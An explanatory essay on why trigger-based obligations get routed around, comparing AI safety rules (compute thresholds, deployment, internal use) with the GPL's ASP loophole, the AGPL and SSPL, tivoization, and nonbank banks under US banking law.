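# Why AI safety obligations tied to specific triggers get routed around

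## What it means to tie an obligation to a trigger

Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have written a growing number of safety obligations for the developers of the most capable AI models. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, report the results to a regulator, publish a safety plan, guard the model against theft or notify the authorities of serious incidents. Some of these obligations are in statutes, such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, and others are public promises by the companies.

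Many AI safety obligations start only when a developer does something specific, such as putting a model on the market, publishing it for download, or using more than a set amount of computation to train it. Until then, the developer has no duty under that provision, however dangerous the model may be. This works well as long as the trigger and the danger arrive together, but badly when a developer can get the same result without setting off the trigger. Software licences, banking statutes and tax codes have a longer record of this problem than AI law does.

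### Purpose, trigger and duty

An obligation tied to a trigger has three parts: a purpose, a trigger and a duty. The drafters' purpose is to prevent a particular harm. The trigger is the event, category or number that determines whether the obligation applies. The duty is what the developer must then do.

Under a hypothetical law, a company must test a model's ability to attack computer networks before releasing the model. The law defines release as giving anyone outside the company a copy of the model or a way to use it. The duty is testing, the trigger is release, and the purpose is to protect the public from dangerous abilities that nobody has measured.

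Now suppose the laboratory trains a very capable model and uses it only internally. Its staff use the model to write software, which the laboratory sells to hospitals and banks. Nobody outside the laboratory has a copy of the model or a login, so no release has happened and the laboratory doesn't have to test anything.

Part of the danger is gone, because a stranger cannot ask this model to plan an attack. But an employee can, and nobody has checked how much the model would help. If the model writes code with serious flaws, the hospitals will run that code. The laboratory has broken no law. It may have chosen this business to escape the testing, or because software sells better than access to a model. The motive affects how one judges the laboratory, but it doesn't change the gap in coverage.

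### The AI vocabulary

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and training is the process that sets them. The definitions that follow draw on the glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). Training starts with pre-training, the stage that uses the most computation, in which the model learns patterns from a large amount of data. The developer can then improve the model in several ways. Fine-tuning trains it on additional data, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. Reinforcement learning rewards it for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

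Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a think-tank primer, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP over a week. At that rate, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU AI Act, would take about 53,000 such chips running for a week. Training compute excludes the compute used for inference, when the finished model produces answers.

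Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run the model, so a developer that wants to keep control usually sells access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to the developer's computers and gets back an answer, while the weights stay on those computers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Others can then reuse, modify or adapt it, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

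Bengio and colleagues define deployment as putting an AI system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings. Statutes differ on whether the developer's own employees count as users. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls a system internally deployed when it is available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is already doing useful work, unlike one still under development. "Release" is an even looser term. It can mean publishing weights, opening an API or putting a chatbot on a website, and a company that promises to do something "before release" often decides for itself which of these counts.

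### Why drafters use triggers

The simplest reason to tie an obligation to an event such as market entry is that regulators can see it. Kwon and Casper point out that a product on sale produces user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from researchers and competitors. A regulator can learn from all of these without asking the company for anything. A system used only inside the company produces no such signals. Kwon and Casper trace the habit of imposing duties at market entry to product regulation, which assumes that companies develop a product before selling it and that harm comes from its use outside the company.

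Large training runs are visible because they need scarce chips and a great deal of energy. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators could follow those resources to the few companies using them. Researchers had also found fairly regular relations between the scale of training and the resulting model's performance, so a regulator could roughly predict from the inputs what kind of advance was coming.

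It also matters how easily and how early a trigger can be measured. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, using simple arithmetic. Outside parties such as cloud providers can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can hardly follow rules about its training data if it discovers only after deployment that the rules applied. An early, definite trigger lets a company know which obligations it faces and plan for them.

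Outside checks matter because widespread "null compliance" can follow when companies alone decide whether they are in scope. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York policy on AI as an example.

Triggers also spare small actors. In the United States, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below a coverage threshold in the Fair Labor Standards Act and are exempt from its record-keeping duties. A training compute threshold can also spare small developers, because compute rises with what a developer spends. But the same threshold may not be equally good at sparing small developers and catching dangerous ones. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size such as headcount, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a highly influential model.

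### Every trigger is a proxy

A proxy is something easy to observe that a rule uses in place of the risk it is meant to reduce. All the common AI triggers are proxies. Training compute stands in for a model's abilities, which in turn stand in for danger. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute a crude proxy for abilities and a cruder one for danger. Deployment stands in for people's exposure to the model. Publication of the weights marks the point where the developer loses control over who uses the model and how. A company's "release" stands in for the moment outsiders first face the risk, and a chip's performance stands in for what its buyer could train or run with it.

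Some error is unavoidable when a rule relies on a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, and that thresholds have to be based on what people can measure. A rule may therefore cover harmless models and miss harmful ones even on the day it takes effect.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize compute thresholds but accept proxies in general, writing that the law "uses proxies all the time". That seems right, but proxies differ in how much control the regulated party has over them, and this matters a good deal for AI. A minimum age for buying alcohol is a poor proxy for many individuals' maturity, but a sixteen-year-old cannot choose to be older. A developer does choose how much compute to use, when to deploy and whether to publish weights, so it can control whether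 a duty tied to one of these choices applies.

### Avoidance, evasion and drift

A trigger can fail to serve its purpose in three ways, the first two of which have long-standing names in tax. The first, evasion, is unlawful breach or concealment. The glossary in the British government's *No Safe Havens 2019* describes tax evasion as always illegal, and as deliberately failing to declare or account for what one owes. A developer commits evasion if it trains a model past a compute threshold and reports a lower number to the regulator.

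Avoidance is lawful conduct that keeps to the wording of an obligation but defeats its purpose. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) give the example of Chrysler, which designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a "light truck" rather than a "passenger car" so that it would be subject to less burdensome environmental requirements. They use the term "avoision" for conduct close to the line between avoidance and evasion, and they apply three tests to it: it follows the letter of the law, it runs against the law's intent, and it is more beneficial than compliance would be.

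The line between avoidance and evasion is not always clear in advance. The same British glossary says that most tax avoidance schemes "simply do not work", so people who thought they had kept to the letter of the law end up owing the tax, sometimes with penalties. The British tax authority nevertheless counts the two separately. *Tax gaps* (2025) attributes 14% of uncollected tax in 2023–24 to evasion and 1% to avoidance.

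Not every adjustment to a trigger is avoidance. Claiming a tax relief for the purpose Parliament intended is ordinary planning, and so is training a smaller, weaker model to stay under a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler support using compute partly because, for a given design and training method, cutting compute generally reduces capability and therefore risk. The case is different when a developer stays under the threshold and still gets the stronger model.

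Drift occurs when changes in technology or markets cause a trigger to stop tracking the risk, without anyone trying to avoid the obligation. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how o1 did better on many tasks when it had more computing time to think, so part of its ability came from inference, which a count of training compute does not include. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly used less training compute than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a Californian bill of that year. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to build such models regardless of any threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every compute-threshold regime in its survey still counts training compute, and none attaches an obligation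 to inference.

Avoidance and drift can look identical from outside. Yew and colleagues also list seed producers who, when the EU began regulating genetically modified organisms, used radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that fell outside the definition. But breeders had been irradiating seeds for decades before the rules, so some producers may have switched methods because of the law while others just carried on. An observer can't tell which from the crops alone. The same difficulty arises with AI developers, who rarely make their reasons for a technical choice public.

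### Rules and standards

Lawyers also distinguish between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that a rule's content is decided before people act, while a standard's content is decided only afterwards, when a court or regulator judges what they did. For example, "Test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP" is a rule, and "Take reasonable care that your models do not cause mass casualties" is a standard.

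Trigger-based drafting makes a duty apply when a defined event occurs or a number is reached, and it tends to produce rules. Purpose-based drafting makes the duty apply whenever the harm or function it addresses is present, in whatever form, and it tends to produce standards. These are only tendencies, since a trigger can contain a vague word that somebody must interpret later. Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use of models but leave the key term "extensively" undefined.

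### The main triggers in AI governance

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international regimes by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that risk assessment, risk mitigation and public disclosure recur across existing frameworks, and that nearly all include security measures, but that the frameworks differ on what to govern. The table gives one instrument for each main trigger. Publication of weights is unusual because it can help remove duties under the EU AI Act, through exemptions for open-source models.

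| Trigger | An instrument that uses it |
|---|---|
| Training compute | California's SB 53 |
| Deployment | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US federal bill, 2025) |
| Publication of weights | EU AI Act (open-source exemptions) |
| A company's own "release" | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Chip performance | US Export Administration Regulations |

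## The GNU General Public License and software run as a web service

Free software developers faced this problem about twenty years before AI regulators did. The main duty in their best-known licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), applies when someone gives another person a copy of a program. By the early 2000s, more and more companies were keeping programs on their own servers and letting people use them through a browser, much as an AI developer can sell API access without publishing a model's weights. The duty didn't apply to these companies because they weren't giving users a copy.

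### Copyleft and the words of the 1991 licence

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and change. Computers usually run a translated version, the object code or binary, which is very hard to alter. A company that supplies only binaries therefore keeps practical control of a program even after selling it.

The Free Software Foundation, a charity that Richard Stallman founded in 1985, wrote the GPL to give users that control. The GPL uses copyleft, which lets anyone copy, change and pass on the program but requires whoever passes it on to supply the source code and grant the same freedoms. Copyright law makes these conditions enforceable, because copying or changing someone else's program normally requires the owner's permission, and the GPL grants that permission only on these conditions.

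Section 2(b) of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991) covers "any work that you distribute or publish" that contains GPL code, and requires the distributor to license the whole work under the GPL. Under section 3, anyone who distributes a binary must "accompany it with the complete corresponding machine-readable source code" or make a written offer to supply it. Section 0 puts everything except copying, distribution and modification outside the licence, and provides that "the act of running the Program is not restricted".

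The GPL's purpose, stated in its preamble, is to make sure the software is free for all its users. Distributing the software triggers a duty to supply its source code. When people ran software on their own machines, almost every user had received a copy, so a duty owed to recipients covered nearly all users. In *The Affero GPL*, Webster (2002) thought the requirement served its purpose well under those conditions and asked what would happen once someone else hosted the software.

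### A million users and no source code

Suppose a firm downloads a GPL program for managing photo albums, and its engineers spend a year improving the search. The firm runs the modified program on its own servers, and a million people upload and search their photographs through a browser.

The firm has modified the program, which section 2 permits, and run it, which section 0 does not restrict. Its users receive web pages, which are the program's output, and the licence covers output only if it is itself a work based on the program. Any code that the site sends to run in the browser could count as a copy, but the improved search code stays on the firm's servers. Because the firm has not distributed that code, it does not have to give anyone the source for it. A competitor that made the same changes and sold the program on disc to ten customers would have to provide the source to all ten.

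The Foundation's own FAQ, which Webster quoted, told organisations that they could modify a program and use it internally without ever releasing it, so the firm is not hiding anything. That permission is easy to accept for a company's own payroll system, but harder to accept when the users are a million people outside the company.

The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* describes the loss to the original developer, who never sees the changes and so can never include them in the next version. RedMonk's *AGPL* (2009) pointed out that Red Hat and Canonical had to share their changes to Linux with competitors because they distributed it, while Amazon and Google did not have to share theirs. Critics called this gap the "ASP loophole", after "application service provider", the term at the time for a company that ran software for others over a network.

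### Affero's added clause

Affero was a San Francisco company, founded in 2001, whose service let members of online communities rate one another's contributions and donate to good causes. Its president, Henry Poole, wanted everyone who used the service to be able to get its source code. According to the abstract for Bradley Kuhn's talk *The Affero GPLv3* (Southern California Linux Expo, 2013), Poole urged the Foundation in 2002 to close the gap. Kuhn, who worked at the Foundation, proposed an approach based on the quine, a program that prints its own source code. If a program already offered its source to users, a licence could forbid anyone to remove that feature.

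Affero (2002) created the Affero General Public License (AGPL) by adding one paragraph, section 2(d), to GPL version 2. The Free Software Foundation (2002) announced its support for the licence on 19 March. Section 2(d) applied to programs that were meant for use over a network and already gave users a way to request the source. Anyone who modified such a program had to keep that facility and offer all network users an equivalent opportunity "to request immediate transmission by HTTP of the complete source code". The duty no longer depended on distribution, but it applied only if the original author had built in the facility.

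Two days after the announcement, Cavalier (2002) pointed out in *Affero GPL. Big loophole?*, a post to a licensing mailing list, that section 2(d) obliged operators only to let users request the source code. He wrote a short program that acknowledged the request and displayed a notice that the section did not oblige the operator to supply anything, then asked the list why this did not comply. A judge might well have held that an opportunity to request something is worthless without an answer. Still, Cavalier was right that the section lacked the plain requirement to supply source found in other GPL terms.

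### Why the Foundation wrote a separate licence

Affero expected version 3 of the GPL to adopt its clause, and section 9 of its licence let people move modified code to that version if the terms were substantially equivalent. The Foundation had said it was considering this, but its 2006 drafts offered the requirement only as an option. Clause 7(b)4 of the second draft, which FSFE's *GPLv3* dates to 27 July 2006, would have let developers attach a network source requirement to their own code.

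Almost nobody liked the option. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) describes "irreconcilable views". The drafters had known that many commercial users opposed a mandatory clause, but the opposition to an optional one surprised them. Some critics wrongly believed that a clause attached to one component would spread to the whole program. Many also feared a large number of slightly different requirements with unpredictable commercial consequences. Developers on the other side wanted the requirement in the GPL itself and thought the wording was too closely tied to particular technology. The Foundation's Smith (2007) gave an example in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*. If someone modified a program to communicate over a protocol like DNS, which computers use to look up internet addresses and which doesn't really support delivering files, the clause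 would still have required that person to maintain the old delivery mechanism.

The Foundation concluded that no redraft could satisfy both groups, and that putting the requirement into the GPL would be "too drastic". It chose to write a separate licence and let developers link code under the two licences in one program. Smith also saw a practical advantage, since people who wanted to avoid the requirement could blacklist one licence by name instead of checking every program for extra terms.

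The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License Version 3* (2007), released on 29 June, replaced "distribute" with "convey", which means any propagation that enables other parties to make or receive copies. Under its definition, "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" is not conveying if no copy is transferred. This expressly excluded hosted services, which the 1991 text had left out by never mentioning them, so the photo firm could now cite a sentence that covered its situation.

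The Free Software Foundation published drafts of the separate licence, AGPL version 3, on 5 June and 14 August 2007, and the final text on 19 November.

### What section 13 requires and what escapes it

AGPL version 3 is GPL version 3 with a new paragraph in section 13. Under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0* (2007), if you modify the program, your version "must prominently offer all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network" an opportunity to receive its source code free of charge. The operator must provide access to the code on a server, so Cavalier's empty reply would not comply. The clause no longer requires HTTP and allows any "standard or customary means" of copying software. It applies whether or not the original program had a download link. If the photo program were under this licence, the firm would have to offer its improved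 search code to all of its million users.

Running a server still doesn't directly trigger the obligation to offer the source. In *Reading AGPL*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell treats the paragraph as an if-statement with two conditions: you have modified the program, and your modified version supports interaction over a network. Yet the preamble focuses on server operators, and Mitchell asks why the drafters didn't simply write that anyone who uses the program to operate a network server must offer the source.

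He suspects that the Foundation's own principles stood in the way. The first of the four freedoms in its definition of free software is to run a program for any purpose, which a condition on running a server would have restricted. The Foundation also wanted its licences to rest on copyright alone, which gives owners clearer power over changes and publication than over use. The Foundation therefore made modification the trigger, as a proxy for operating a service.

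Section 13 of the AGPL applies only to modified versions, so a company that runs a program exactly as it received it has no duty under that section to offer its users the source code. If the original developer built in a download link, removing the link is a modification and triggers the duty. But if there was no link, users may never find out which program is running, let alone which version.

The person who modifies a program and the person who runs it may also be different people. Mitchell imagines a developer who adds a feature to a blogging program and privately gives the code to a friend, who hosts a blog with it but has modified nothing. The maintainer could argue from the preamble that the friend should still offer the source, but Mitchell expects that argument to fail if a court finds the wording of section 13 clear.

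A large service also contains much code besides the AGPL program. DeVault (2020), in *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda*, discusses a case Google raised, in which Google Maps stores its data in PostGIS and PostGIS is under the AGPL. Google thought it would have to release the Maps code, but DeVault replies that it would have to release only its changes to PostGIS. DeVault's reading seems better, since the duty covers the source of "your version" of the program. But it is unclear what counts as part of a "version" when a service consists of many programs calling one another over a network. According to *The AGPL Radioactive by Design*, an undated guide for engineering managers, there is almost no case law to settle this. People often cite the long litigation between the database company Neo4j and a small consultancy, but that case concerns whether a recipient may remove a restriction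 the copyright holder added, and no court in it has interpreted the network clause.

Section 13 can also apply too broadly. In *Avoiding AGPL Abuse*, Oliva gives the example of a shipping company that uses a server program to work out its routes and prices. Customers enter the size of a package and get a quotation. In Oliva's view, the company is doing its own computing, so it is the user whose freedom the licence ought to protect. But if it modifies an AGPL program for this job, it must offer its improvements to every customer. Oliva would like wording that separates a company's own computing from computing done for others, but he doubts that anyone can yet draft it in enforceable terms.

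Whether unmodified use is a gap depends on what one wants the license to achieve. The GNU Project's stated aim was for developers to get improvements back, and an operator who has made no improvements has none to give. A software company that hopes to earn money from its program may still consider unmodified use a gap.

### MongoDB's stronger licence

The company MongoDB released its popular database under the AGPL from 2009 to 2018. By then large cloud companies such as Amazon were selling access to open source databases as a service. The AGPL didn't require them to publish any new source code if they ran a database unmodified or kept their improvements in separate software around it.

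On 16 October 2018 MongoDB (2018) announced the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The SSPL is GPL version 3 with a new section 13, which MongoDB wrote because of what its *Server Side Public License FAQ* calls confusion about the "trigger and scope" of the AGPL's clause. The new trigger is offering the program to third parties as a service, whether or not the provider has modified it. In *Approval*, a message to the Open Source Initiative's licence-review list, MongoDB argued that this trigger was narrower than the AGPL's. It is narrower in one respect, because it doesn't apply to a company that modifies the database to run its own shop.

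The duty, however, is far wider. *SSPL is a free license* (smurf, 2025), a reader's comment on the news site LWN, quotes the definition, which requires the provider to release the source of every program it uses to make the service available, so that a user could run an instance of the same service. This includes management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software. A provider can no longer avoid releasing improvements by moving them into a separate program, because the duty covers that program too.

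The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences as open source, accepted the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) in March 2008. It never accepted the SSPL. Members of its review list objected that complying with section 13 was not feasible in common technology environments. Horowitz (2018), in *Approval*, submitted a revised version for MongoDB that November, but the company later withdrew it. The Open Source Initiative explains in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* that approval had clearly become unlikely. It calls such licences "fauxpen" source because they take rights away from users while their owners still describe the product as open.

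*Imported Rant* (geek.co.il, 2024) disputes that verdict, arguing that section 13 is the only meaningful difference between the SSPL and the GPL and that it merely makes life harder for cloud providers. But section 13 is the part in dispute. *SSPL is a free license* (2025), by another LWN reader, rqosa, cites a 2019 argument by Bruce Perens, the main author of the Open Source Definition, that the section breaks two of the definition's criteria, which forbid discrimination against fields of endeavour and restrictions on other software. The license's text supports him on the second criterion, since it sets conditions on backup and monitoring programs even if they contain none of MongoDB's code.

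Other companies followed MongoDB. Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, announced a move to the SSPL in January 2021. *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts Elastic's accusation that Amazon had played unfairly, and criticises the Open Source Initiative's response. Redis, another database company, replaced its permissive licence in March 2024 with terms that included the SSPL. But both products lost the open source label as a result, and according to Sonar's *What I learned from the Server Side Public License*, major Linux distributions don't include SSPL software in their repositories. Elastic added the AGPL, which MongoDB had abandoned because of its limits, as an option in 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025.

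### Adoption and corporate bans

Few developers chose the AGPL at first. RedMonk reported in April 2009 that Ohloh, a directory of open source projects, listed 102,645 projects under the GPL and 1,189 under GPL version 3, compared with 110 under the AGPL and 49 under AGPL version 3. The Register's *Google open source guru* (2011) reports that in Google's survey of more than 31 million projects on the web, 48% used the GPL, while the AGPL was among the many licences with less than 5% each.

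The PostgreSQL extension Citus has used the AGPL since 2016, and the dashboard software Grafana and the storage system MinIO switched to it in 2021. Many companies that make such products offer the AGPL version free and sell a commercial licence to customers who don't want its obligations. Kuhn complained in 2013 that this had become the licence's most common use, and called it corrupted.

Some customers do avoid AGPL code. Google's *AGPL Policy* imposes what it calls an "aggressively-broad ban" on using the code at the company, and bars staff from installing AGPL programs even on their laptops without explicit authorisation. Google's main products are network services built from closely connected code, and it fears that one careless import could oblige it to publish the source of Search or Gmail. Chris DiBona, who ran its open source programme, gave The Register a more mundane reason in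 2011, saying that the ban saved engineering time and that Google needed little of the AGPL software available. Yahoo's *The AGPL license* also tells engineers to assume they may not use AGPL code, with rare exceptions.

Google and Yahoo have banned the licence by name, which is in effect what Smith said people could do. A blanket ban is a legitimate way to avoid section 13, because nobody has to use a particular program, but it means that the companies with the largest network services seldom release source code under the clause. Developers of AI models can't refuse a statute in the same way, although they may be able to choose where they operate.

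### Devices that refuse modified software

The GPL also had problems when its trigger did occur. Some manufacturers sold devices containing GPL software and supplied the source code, as the licence required. Customers could change and compile the code, but the devices would not run the result. The manufacturers had fully complied with the licence, yet customers still could not change how their devices worked. Free software developers called this "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder.

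The Foundation was much bolder about technical locks than it had been about web services. Its 2007 rationale explained that GPL version 2 required source code because a binary without source denies people the effective freedom to change a program, and that a technical lock can do the same harm. GPL version 3 therefore requires the seller of a "User Product" to supply "Installation Information" along with the source.

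The drafters first tried to define exactly which cryptographic keys a manufacturer had to hand over. Some readers found the definition too complex, and others thought it covered too much. Under the final wording, the manufacturer must provide whatever "methods, procedures, authorization keys, or other information" a person needs to install and run a modified version on the device. The information must also be enough that the device does not stop working properly just because someone has changed the software. The definition depends on what the information achieves, so it still covers a manufacturer that invents a new kind of lock.

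"User Product" is a narrower category, and the drafters defined it to be hard to escape. They borrowed the definition of a consumer product from an American warranty statute, the Magnuson-Moss Act, which courts had interpreted generously for three decades. They then added anything designed or sold for incorporation into a dwelling, because the settled reading of that Act left out some building components. Doubtful cases count as covered. Coverage depends on how people normally use that type of product, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the duty by selling a household device to a business. The duty applies when the buyer gets possession permanently or for a fixed term, "regardless of how the transaction is characterized", so calling a sale a lease does not remove it.

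Specialised business equipment falls outside the category. The Foundation had found that some organisations preferred not to control their own systems, and it believed that most if not all of the locked devices running GPL software were consumer electronics. The licence also exempts software that nobody can replace, such as code in permanent memory. A manufacturer could use this exemption to avoid the duty, but only by giving up its own ability to update the device.

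### A loophole, or a case the 1991 text never addressed

Mitchell writes that companies exploited the ASP loophole and still do. RedMonk quotes Fabrizio Capobianco of the software company Funambol accusing Google of building a business on the loophole and pushing to keep it in GPL version 3. But Kuhn, who helped devise the first fix, said in 2013 that it "wasn't really a loophole", only an issue that was not relevant when the Foundation drafted version 2 in 1991.

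For the 1991 text, Kuhn's reading fits the facts better. The drafters had expressly left the running of programs unrestricted. This is a case of drift, because companies built web services to meet customer demand, and a search engine has to run on its owner's servers whatever licence its components carry. RedMonk also noted that Google had shared some of its changes, publishing patches for the database MySQL and contributing 965 changes to Linux over a series of releases, though RedMonk conceded that outsiders could not know what Google held back.

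The Foundation debated hosted services for five years, then explicitly excluded them from the GPL and offered the AGPL to any developer who wanted the stronger rule. Since June 2007, a company that modifies a GPL version 3 program and runs it as a service has been doing something the Foundation knowingly allowed, so neither "drift" nor "avoidance" describes the situation well.

Locked devices come closer to avoidance. A manufacturer that supplies the source but blocks every modified version follows the wording of GPL version 2 while defeating its purpose. Even then, the manufacturer's motive may not be to avoid the license. The Free Software Foundation's *FSF Releases the GNU General Public License, Version 3* (2007) notes that companies typically used such locks to impose features like digital copy restrictions. A manufacturer might have wanted those features even if the GPL had never existed.

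## Bank regulation, nonbank banks and shadow banking

### Why governments regulate banks

Banks have arranged their business around legal definitions for much longer than software companies have, and with far more money at stake. Governments regulate banks mainly because of how banks fund themselves. A bank lends to home buyers and businesses for years at a time, but gets much of the money from depositors who can withdraw it at any time. Usually only a few do. If many withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its loans quickly for less than they are worth, and the last depositors to ask may get nothing. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw as soon as others seem likely to, even if the loans are sound.

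Governments prevent most bank runs by insuring deposits and by having central banks lend to banks in trouble. But an insured depositor has little reason to care what the bank does with the money. The bank's owners also have too little reason to be careful because, as Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2012) explain in *Securitization without risk transfer*, they don't bear the costs that their risks impose on other banks and the rest of the economy. Regulators therefore require banks to have capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses first. Capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so a bank can earn more if it finds a way to lend with less capital.

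### The two-part definition of a bank

American law also restricts who may own a bank. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 put companies that controlled two or more banks under Federal Reserve supervision. Such a company could not buy a bank in another state unless that state allowed it, and it had to stay out of most other businesses. Congress wanted to prevent a few large groups from controlling credit and using it to favour their own companies. These restrictions all depended on how the Act defined "bank".

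Congress narrowed the definition of a bank twice. The 1956 version covered any national bank, state bank, savings bank or trust company. It turned out to include small industrial banks, which the Federal Reserve saw no reason to regulate in this way. In 1966 Congress limited the definition to institutions whose depositors have a "legal right to withdraw on demand". In 1970 it added the condition that the institution also make commercial loans, which are loans to businesses. The Federal Reserve had told a Senate committee that this condition would probably affect one trust company in Boston.

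The 1970 statute was mainly meant to close a different gap, the exemption for companies that owned a single bank. They had been exempt because in 1956 the typical one was a local firm with a small local bank. Their number grew from about 117 then to more than 890 by the end of 1969, when their banks held 43% of all deposits in insured commercial banks. The country's six largest banks had all formed such companies or announced plans to, which left them free to go into insurance, property and other businesses. Congress ended the exemption, but the same statute added the condition that created the next one.

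A company that wanted a bank without the restrictions could now get one in two ways. It could buy a bank, stop its business lending, and keep the checking accounts and consumer loans. Or it could keep lending to businesses and offer negotiable order of withdrawal (NOW) accounts instead of ordinary checking accounts. Customers with NOW accounts write checks as usual, but they have no legal right to their money on demand because the bank can require notice before a withdrawal, though it hardly ever does. Either kind of institution, known as a nonbank bank, could have a bank charter and federal deposit insurance without being a "bank" under the Act.

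Few companies used nonbank banks in the 1970s. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, they began to get attention in about 1980, when high interest rates and new technology were making deposits more attractive to other industries. Sears, J.C. Penney, Merrill Lynch and the conglomerate Gulf & Western all acquired one. Deposits at the Sears nonbank bank grew from $27 million to $1.05 billion within a year. Bank holding companies also used nonbank banks to take deposits in states where they could not own a bank. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that one applicant, Dimension Financial, planned to open 31 of them in 25 states. By 1987 there were more than two hundred nonbank banks, and over two hundred applications were pending.

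Much of this was avoidance, most clearly when a company bought a working bank and shut down its business lending so that it no longer met the Act's definition of a bank. But savings banks in Massachusetts introduced NOW accounts in 1972 to compete with commercial banks for customers, and the accounts became useful for staying outside the Act only later.

### The Federal Reserve's wider definition and the Supreme Court

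The Federal Reserve Board first refused applications for nonbank banks, which led to lawsuits. In 1984 it rewrote both halves of the definition by regulation. Demand deposits now included any deposit payable on demand "as a matter of practice", which covered NOW accounts. Commercial loans now included any loan except one to an individual for personal, family, household or charitable purposes. They also included purchases of commercial paper (short-term debt that companies sell to investors) and similar instruments, because some nonbank banks extended credit to businesses only in that form.

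The Board argued that nonbank banks had an unfair advantage because they offered functionally equivalent services without following the same rules. It also objected that they mixed banking with commerce and let companies cross state lines without the states' consent. Other parts of the government disagreed. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, had given preliminary approval to hundreds of nonbank banks, and the U.S. Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance* (1985) urged the Supreme Court to rule against the Board.

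In *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court, without dissent, rejected the Federal Reserve Board's attempt to broaden the definition of a bank. On deposits, it held that no amount of agency expertise could make "legal right" mean a right to do something "as a matter of practice". On loans, it found that people in finance used "commercial loan" for a direct loan that a bank negotiates with a business customer, and used other terms for purchases in the open market. The Board itself had read the term that way throughout the 1970s. In a 1977 decision, it had acknowledged that savings and loan associations resembled banks but said that Congress should decide whether to treat them as banks.

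The Board then argued that the "plain purpose" of the Act was to regulate institutions functionally equivalent to banks, and that the definition should not be read in a way that defeated this purpose. The Court replied that courts look for a statute's purpose first in its language. Congress could have defined a bank as any institution offering the functional equivalent of banking services, but it instead listed particular transactions, and that wording reflected a political compromise about how far the law should go. The Court agreed that NOW accounts and checking accounts generally serve the same purpose and that there was much to be said for regulating both, but it said the Board "has no power to correct flaws that it perceives" in its statute.

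The Board also relied on its power under the Act to issue regulations to "prevent evasions". According to a U.S. Justice Department brief in an earlier case, a lower court had relied on the same power to hold that the Board should have refused an application by the company U.S. Trust, even though the plan fitted the literal definition. In *Dimension*, the Supreme Court answered in a footnote that the power lets the Board police conduct within the Act's boundaries but not move them. Many tax codes have a general anti-avoidance rule that covers arrangements that fit the wording, but Congress had not given the Board one.

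The Court's reasoning is hard to fault on this statute. Congress had deliberately narrowed the definition twice, and in 1970 it meant to exclude institutions that did not lend to businesses. A regulator that appeals to the purpose of such a law has to explain away the exclusions Congress intended. Still, the Board was right about what was happening in the market, and the number of nonbank banks kept growing while it argued its case.

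### Congress changes the trigger

Congress corrected the definition of a bank in August 1987. Under the *Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987*, the definition covers any bank with federal deposit insurance, whatever loans it makes. It also covers any uninsured institution that makes commercial loans and takes either demand deposits or deposits that customers can withdraw "by check or similar means", such as NOW accounts.

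Deposit insurance is a much better trigger than commercial lending. Sears could easily give up business loans because it wanted to lend to shoppers, but giving up insurance would have been harder because insured deposits were a cheap source of funding and a large part of the reason to own a bank. Insurance is also more directly connected to the danger, because it removes depositors' reason to watch the bank.

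Existing nonbank banks kept their exemption if their owners had controlled them on 5 March 1987, but on terms meant to keep them small. They could not enter new activities or, after the first year, increase their assets by more than 7% in any twelve months. An owner that acquired another bank lost the exemption and had to sell within 180 days. Even these limits were hard to secure, and the Senate Banking Committee (1988) wrote to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, of a "long and bitter struggle" against nonbank banks that had resisted every attempt to close the loophole.

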